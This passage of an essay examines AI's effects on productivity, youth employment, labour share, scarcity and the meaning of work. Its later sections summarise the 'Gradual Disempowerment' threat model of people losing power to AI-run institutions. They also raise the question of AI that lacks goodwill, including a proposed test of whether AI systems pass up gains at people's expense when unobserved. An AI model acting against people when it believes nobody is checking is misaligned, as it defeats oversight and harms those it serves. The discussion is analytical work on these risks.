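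People have also gained leisure that weekly working hours don't measure. They start work later in life, have longer holidays and spend many more years in retirement than their grandparents did.

### Whether AI has raised output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) has the newest American figures. In businesses outside farming, productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate since 2020. This could be the start of a boom, but a single quarter is a poor guide, and the Bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Over the whole year productivity rose by 2.4 percent.

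US labor productivity has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. This is well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). AI may be adding something by now, but growth is still far below the rates that Americans' survey answers implied for 2030.

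Ordinary productivity growth would be enough to deliver Keynes's 15-hour week if people took all of it as time off. If output per hour grew 2.3 percent a year, in about 36 years Americans could produce in 15 hours what they now produce in 34. There is little sign of this shift to leisure. Total hours worked were slightly higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), professionals who use generative AI report that it cuts their working time by about 2.8 percent, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. In a large Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

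### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divides the ranking into fifths.

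Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent. Employers have been hiring fewer young people in the exposed jobs, not dismissing them faster.

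The first version of the paper, from August 2025, put the gap at 13 percent, and a later version put it at 16. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. On the simpler measure the economists now use, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has grown by four points in about a year.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, which is consistent with AI being a cause. Employment has held steady or risen where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. But the gap shrinks by about half when the economists account for how many people in each occupation have degrees. This could be because young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from books. In the second case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect.

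Some of the divergence between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and a sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 made many companies hire less. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a note by the same three economists, argues that interest rates poorly explain a decline that falls so heavily on beginners.

Recessions, however, have hurt young workers in much the same way. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used official records to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. The recent relative job loss for the young was about 16 percent. The same method gave losses of about 15 and 18 percent for the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, before generative AI was in use. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up.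 AI may still have contributed to the recent loss, but a loss concentrated among the young is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

#### Studies that find little

Humlum and Vestergaard could see which workers and workplaces had taken up chatbots, whereas the ADP records show only which occupations might be affected. They linked a survey of 25,000 Danes in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and programmers, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, users had fared the same as similar non-users on both measures, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no further at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others.

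This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, because the effects of a technology should normally appear first in the firms that use it. But a firm without chatbots might stop hiring beginners because it expects to need fewer of them soon, and this comparison would not detect that. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

More recent American studies disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by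 13 percent. Both could be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of every subject, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the lost earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors.

Studies of the whole workforce also tend to find little effect from AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale University found little change in the mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's October 2026 update still found no clear sign of an effect. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change among them would barely show in figures for the whole workforce.

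A study can also find no effect because its data are too imprecise to reveal one. Americans used generative AI for only 4 to 6 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them about 2 percent of those hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) considered a scenario in which employers turned all of that saved time into lost jobs. On their assumptions, two comparisons based on the main American household survey could not have ruled out job losses that large.

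AI agents may have a larger effect than chatbots. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, examined 34.8 million job advertisements from American public companies. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, companies more exposed to agents increased their job advertising less than others did. The difference was 4.7 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, and it was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure was measured by how closely a company's share price moves with the use of agents, so it reflects what investors believe. A company that investors expect AI to damage might cut hiring without using agents itself.

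These studies make it fairly certain that some young people are starting their careers more slowly, and plausible that AI is part of the reason. They don't support the idea that workers in general have become unnecessary. Beginners matter more than their numbers suggest because they would later become experienced staff. If companies stop training them, the fears of obsolescence and deskilling become the same problem, because fewer people will develop expertise.

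### Twice the output and less pay

Suppose AI brings plenty. An economy produces 100 units of goods a year, and workers receive 60 percent of the value as pay, a percentage called the labour share. The rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Then output doubles, but machines do most of the work and the labour share falls to 20 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
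| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 160 |

The country is twice as rich, but its workers can buy a third less than before. To keep their pay at 60, they would need 30 percent of the larger output. The outcome also depends on who owns the machines. If the workers held equal shares in them, each would be twice as well off. The American and Australian societies in *Manna* differ in who owns the machines.

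The American labour share has fallen, though by much less than in the example. It was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947. AI cannot explain most of this fall, because the share has already been between about 54 and 57 percent for most of the time since 2010. Economists have blamed other causes, including trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies.

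Workers' pay is rising more slowly than output. Over the past year, hourly pay and benefits grew by 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour grew by 2.4 percent. Corporations outside finance made 18.7 percent more profit on each unit they produced. A year is too short to show a trend, and many workers receive a little of that profit through shares in their pensions. But if AI continues to raise output, these figures will show whether most people are getting any of the gains.

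Governments can also redistribute market income through taxes. In the example, a 12.5 percent tax on the owners' income of 160 units would raise 20 units, enough to restore workers to 60 and still leave the owners with 140, up from 40. Whether the owners would allow the tax is a political question, and they would have more money than before to spend on opposing it.

### What stays scarce

Machines that make goods cheap cannot make everything cheap. Flats overlooking a particular park would still be limited in number even if money stopped mattering within ten years, as Elon Musk expects. If everyone's income doubled, people would bid twice as much for those flats, and the same number of families would live in them. Builders can add floors, and people can move, but nobody can make more land where most people want to live.

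Status is scarce for a different reason. If people want to be first, no increase in output can satisfy them all, as Keynes saw. Banks makes the same point in *Look to Windward*, where people who can have a copy of any object want seats at Ziller's new symphony so badly that they start trading favours for them and come close to reinventing money.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. As other workers become more productive and better paid, musicians' pay has to rise too or they will take other jobs, so live music becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The same applies to nursing, teaching small children and listening to somebody's troubles, which also depend on a person's limited time and attention. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that human work will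 disappear, since people may go on paying for a person even when a machine could do the task. The argument is weaker where people come to like the machine as much, and some already use chatbots for company and advice.

Energy limits AI itself, because data centres, the buildings of computers that run AI models, need a great deal of electricity. They also need land and water, and their neighbours can object. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, which uses a count by the broadcaster CNBC. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

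The votes will probably make AI slower and more expensive to expand, but they won't stop it, because companies can build somewhere else. The voters also refused something that investors want, which nobody in *R.U.R.* manages to do. New power stations could ease the shortage of electricity, whereas nothing can ease the shortage of first places. But people who live near the sites for those stations may oppose them too.

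### Whether people stop striving

Keynes looked to the rich of his own day, whom he called "our advance guard", for evidence about a life of leisure, and thought most of them had failed disastrously at it. Researchers now have better evidence, including from trials in which they give people money and track what they do.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash payments. Between 2020 and 2023, it randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to get $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to get $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the employment results in 2024. People who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less, on average, than the comparison group, and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Not counting the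 payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less, an eighth of what the trial gave them.

The recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not get better jobs, and education did not clearly increase overall. A companion study by Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the money greatly reduced stress and hunger at first, but these benefits faded, and after the first year the recipients' mental health was no better than the comparison group's. These results give little support to the hope that security would release a burst of creativity. But nearly everyone who would have worked kept working, unlike the passengers in *WALL-E*, who spend their days in floating chairs.

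The payments lasted only three years, so anyone who gave up a career would have needed it again when the money stopped. Lottery winners keep their money, yet David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners in Sweden reduced their earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize each year. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues later found that people who had won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives more than a decade afterwards.

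#### Losing work and leaving it

People who lose their jobs usually do much worse. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time and the library had stopped charging, yet they borrowed only about half as many books as before. Men walked more slowly and could hardly say what they had done all morning. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty.

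An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 people to receive simple paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. The work improved psychological wellbeing much more than the money alone did, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugees in a camp have little else to do, so people with clubs, gardens and relatives nearby might benefit less from such work.

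Retirement does less harm than unemployment, although retired people don't work either. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. So part of the harm of unemployment is the shame of not working when others expect you to. In the United States, Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues found that people's sense of purpose rose after retirement, mainly among those who had left jobs they disliked.

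People may also need fewer hours of work than they have now. Using British surveys, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that about eight hours of paid work a week brought the mental health benefits of having a job, and that longer hours added little. People who choose such short hours may be unusual, but the finding suggests that Keynes's fifteen hours would more than satisfy the need for work he described.

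None of this evidence comes from a world where nobody's work is needed. The OpenResearch recipients and the Swedish winners lived among people with jobs, could go back to work, and bought things that other people had made. The unemployed have lost income and standing as well as occupation, and retired people can look back on decades when others depended on them. If everyone were in the same position, the shame might disappear, as it seems to have done for the Germans. But a child who grew up in such a world would have no working life to look back on and no reason to expect one, and economists have never been able to study people in that condition. Employees today can also strike or resign, which employers have to take into account, but people living on payments from the owners of machines would have nothing comparable to withhold.

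## Arguments about futures that no study can yet observe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people with no labour to withhold could also lose their influence over governments and companies. No study can yet observe such a future, or show whether a society like Iain M. Banks's Culture could exist, or whether life would still have meaning if machines did everything better than people. But arguments about these futures rest on premises about how states, machines and people behave, and some of those premises have consequences people could look for now.

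### When nobody needs people's work

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments and markets mostly give people what they want, though far from always. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people to do the work, which limits how badly they can treat people. In markets, anyone with money can buy a cup of coffee, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

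If AI does the work better and more cheaply, governments and companies need people less. Strikes lose their force, and people without wages have little to spend. Governments and companies then more closely follow their other incentives, such as military strength and profit, even where these harm people. Changes in one area also spread to others, since rich companies can lobby governments and influence public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to affect events or obtain resources, perhaps even those they need to survive.

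For states, they look at three things that citizens now provide.

| What citizens provide | How it protects them | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, largely on their work | The state gains from educated, productive people | Taxes on the profits of AI |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and a government can't afford to antagonise them | Automated surveillance and weapons |
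| Lawmakers, officials and judges | They use discretion, and other people can question them | AI that drafts, interprets and applies the law |

The argument combines the overtaking stories with the outsourcing stories. Machines have to become better than people at nearly every job, but they don't need to want power. People themselves hand over the jobs, because any company or country that refuses falls behind its competitors, much as in *R.U.R.* before the revolt. The change could be pleasant for a long time, with higher incomes, less crime and better public services. People would still vote, but AI systems would advise the politicians and write and carry out the laws.

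Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario hardly resist. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, whereas in the past people have often noticed what a technology was doing to them and organised against it. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same in all countries, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict a technology if it wants to.

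This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. The Luddites lost after the government sent soldiers and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. The screenwriters won concessions partly because the studios still needed scripts from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of resistance to become harder as companies stop needing workers and governments use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, since he thinks AI could lead to open conflict between people who depend on the industry and people it has displaced.

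Much depends on whether governments stop listening to people whose work nobody needs. Retired people are a counterexample, since few employers need them but politicians court them because they vote. However, they are a minority, most have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so their position might be less secure if nobody else's work were needed either.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that can pay less attention to their citizens because they live on oil revenue. The evidence on oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that it did hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the revenue. Norway was a democracy before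 it found oil and has remained one. So a government that does not need its people will not necessarily ignore them. It matters who controls the new income, and whether courts, parties and a free press are already strong. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison may understate the danger from AI.

Sharing out the profits would not remove the problem. If the state taxed AI companies to support everyone else, people would depend on the state for income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. Owning shares like those in *Manna* would protect people better, but only while the courts upheld their ownership.

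Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of output, and how many major company decisions AI systems make. Those figures would show how much the economy still needs people, but not whether people still have a say. The most informative case would be the first country to get most of its revenue from AI companies. The argument would gain a lot of support if that country let its schools decline and its elections lose their effect, and would lose some if it kept both strong, as oil-rich Norway has. Rising wages would not count against the argument, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task.

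### Whether the Culture could exist

The Minds in Banks's novels need almost nothing from people and treat them well anyway. If such a society is possible, people could stop being useful without losing everything else. The historian Niall Ferguson doubts that it is possible in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026). He lists four assumptions behind the novels: AI brings limitless abundance, its priorities match those of humans and similar species, intergalactic travel is possible, and the universe has many other civilisations. He sets the last two aside, since they would need new technology and probably violations of the laws of physics, and calls the first two "very unlikely".

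Part of his column is about Banks's politics and dialogue, which have no bearing on whether the Culture could exist. He also overstates how far the Culture travels, since Banks confines it to one galaxy. Banks's own essay calls AI probably inevitable but concedes that faster-than-light travel isn't likely.

The Culture's abundance does depend partly on space. About thirty trillion people live in a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars, an average of no more than 300 per star, while more than eight billion of us share the sun. Its people also limit their demands. By convention each has one child, and Banks describes the economy as limited only by "imagination, philosophy (and manners)". Ferguson is probably right about limitless abundance, since good land and status would stay scarce, but a society needs much less than that to ensure that nobody goes without. The sunlight that reaches the earth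 carries several thousand times the energy people use, so physics allows plenty of food, medicine and manufactured goods for everyone.

His doubt about the machines' priorities is harder to answer. Banks admits that real AIs might "refuse to have anything to do with their human creators". He adds that the design of their software may help, but doesn't explain how. AIs have designed other AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history. Banks leaves out the difficult step, which was the first generation that people must have designed.

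As a novelist, Banks is free to assume that the Minds care about people and ask how everyone would live. His answers are interesting whether or not engineers could ever build a Mind. Ferguson's objection has more force against Elon Musk, who uses the novels to describe what he thinks will happen. The novels assume that the machines are friendly, so they are not evidence that real ones would be.

Banks argued that an AI would find the idea of filling the universe with copies of itself mad and boring, because intelligent beings enjoy discovering things. The AIs in his Culture stories enjoy discovery because their designers made them want to experience and understand. A machine without that wish would not get bored, however intelligent it was.

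If AI systems created abundance but had no goodwill toward people, the result could resemble the worst case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which the economy booms while AI systems outbid people for land and energy. The essay on Banks in The New Atlantis describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale, and says that understanding it requires first understanding the Minds, the AIs that run the Culture.

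Prices could test the first assumption. Ferguson would look too gloomy if rent, electricity and medical care became cheap even for people on the lowest incomes by 2036, Musk's date, and about right if only manufactured goods did. Evidence for the second assumption would be AI systems that passed up chances to gain at people's expense when they had no sign that anyone was checking. Developers would have to repeat the test over several generations as AI does more of the design, because the Culture depends on each generation passing its goodwill on to the next. The over-persistent agents of 2026 count only slightly against this assumption.

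### Whether thinking with a machine is a loss

Even machines that cared about people might do so much thinking for them that people lost the ability. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a change is a loss. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of their own memory, and that they will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats itself.

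Thamus was probably right that people with books would memorise less. But writing also let them compare arguments, check calculations and build on the work of strangers, and few people would give it up for a better memory. Socrates's own complaint, that a text can't answer questions, doesn't apply to a chatbot. Being able to ask questions can make a chatbot a better teacher than a scroll, but it also makes it easier to leave the thinking to the chatbot.

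In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are part of the mind. *Situated Psychology* quotes their summary: "Cognitive processes ain't (all) in the head". In their best-known example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explains their view that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their general principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

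Clark applied his view of the mind to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), writing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, a person who thinks with AI may have a larger mind rather than a weaker one.

A notebook, however, doesn't form judgements. Otto wrote the address down himself after learning it and accepting it as true. Clark and Chalmers listed that earlier acceptance among the features that make the notebook like a memory, though they weren't sure it was essential. Someone who asks an AI a new question hasn't already accepted the answer in this way. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a calculator does the arithmetic but needs a person to apply it sensibly, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

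Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and what a tool contributes. A writer may accept an ending that an AI suggests, for example, and feel that it was what she was looking for, even though she never had it in mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* recommends looking at how people and tools divide the thinking across a whole task. For instance, a student might set the goal and interpret the answer that an AI produces.

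People have always relied on the judgement of doctors, newspapers and friends, so relying on outside judgement can't be the whole problem. Nobody calls a doctor part of the patient's mind, and the patient can ask for reasons or get a second opinion. AI advice is no worse in principle if people treat it as advice. It becomes a problem when they believe it automatically, as Otto believes his notebook. Such trust helps make the notebook resemble a memory, but it is also close to what Shaw and Nave called cognitive surrender.

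If an AI counts as part of its user's mind, dependence on it also becomes more serious. Anyone who tampered with Otto's notebook would be damaging his memory, and a company that changes its model overnight may be harming millions of users in a similar way.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, announced a Council on AI Ethics in 2026 to discuss what AI means for human purpose. Its founding document, The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), asks "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before asking what to do about AI. The council expects a pluralistic society to give more than one answer, which seems right. Losing the ability to write a letter of condolence matters to someone who thinks a friend should find the words, but hardly at all to someone who only wants the letter sent. Schools, however, have to decide now what children should learn to do unaided,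 even though people don't agree about human nature.

An experiment could test whether people use AI to extend their thinking or surrender their thinking to it. Volunteers would agree to use an AI whose advice sometimes changed without notice. If their opinions changed with the advice and they couldn't say why, they would have surrendered their judgment to the AI. If they noticed the changes, objected, and still did better with AI than alone, Clark's description of extended thinking would fit.

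Evidence from the board game Go already gives him some support. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that they made better decisions and tried more new moves after AI began to beat the best humans in 2016. The players could not consult AI during their games, so they must have learned something from it. Some of the gain may come from memorised openings, though, and professionals study much harder than most people who use a chatbot.

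### Life when nothing needs doing

Those players got better at something that machines do even better. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought such activities could fill a life. The hero of his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) comes from Aesop's fable about an insect that plays all summer while the ants work. Suits defines playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules that make the task harder because without them there would be no game. Suits argued that in a utopia where machines supplied everything, people would have nothing left to do but play games, although some of those games would look like carpentry or science.

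Near the end of the book, he also describes how this could go wrong. The Grasshopper has a vision in which people decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers.

John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for many people and that they should welcome its end. He sees two ways for people to respond. They could merge with technology to keep up with the machines, or they could stop competing and put their effort into games, art and communities of their own, where less depends on the result. Danaher prefers the second option, which he calls a virtual utopia, although it need not involve computers.

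Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort has no practical use at all. Earlier writers mostly described utopias that still had scarcity and illness but dealt with them fairly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out. In a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" means that nobody needs a job, and Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" means that even effort spent on oneself is pointless. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles during sleep, and brain editing could supply new skills without study, so even Suits's golfer would no longer need to practise.

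AI could still design absorbing challenges for people, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Similarly, in Banks's Culture, the amount of supervision factories require can be adjusted to match how much people want to do, but a supervisor who knows this has reason to doubt that she is needed.

On Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, as Hammerton summarises it, it would be a serious loss if all human effort became redundant, because a meaningful life has to be directed towards good things in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than they have now. Hammerton accepts this as one plausible theory, but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals or explain how to weigh rich experiences against a lack of meaning.

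Bostrom's starting assumption may also be too strong, because some things are valuable only when a particular person does them. A machine could write a better wedding speech than the bride's father, but she may want to hear from him. His effort then produces something no machine can supply. People would still have many things worth doing themselves, though those with few close relationships would have fewer.

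Surveys can show whether people find games fulfilling enough, though they can't establish what makes a life meaningful. Games that machines have mastered offer some early evidence. Millions of people play chess online, although the best programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019 and said that even if he became number one, there would be an opponent nobody could defeat.

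Mathematics will be more informative than chess because it also has practical uses. If able students keep choosing it over the next ten years, and their teachers still find the work worthwhile, that would support Suits and Danaher. If they leave, or stay only in areas where AI still needs their help, the worry about uselessness would look more serious.
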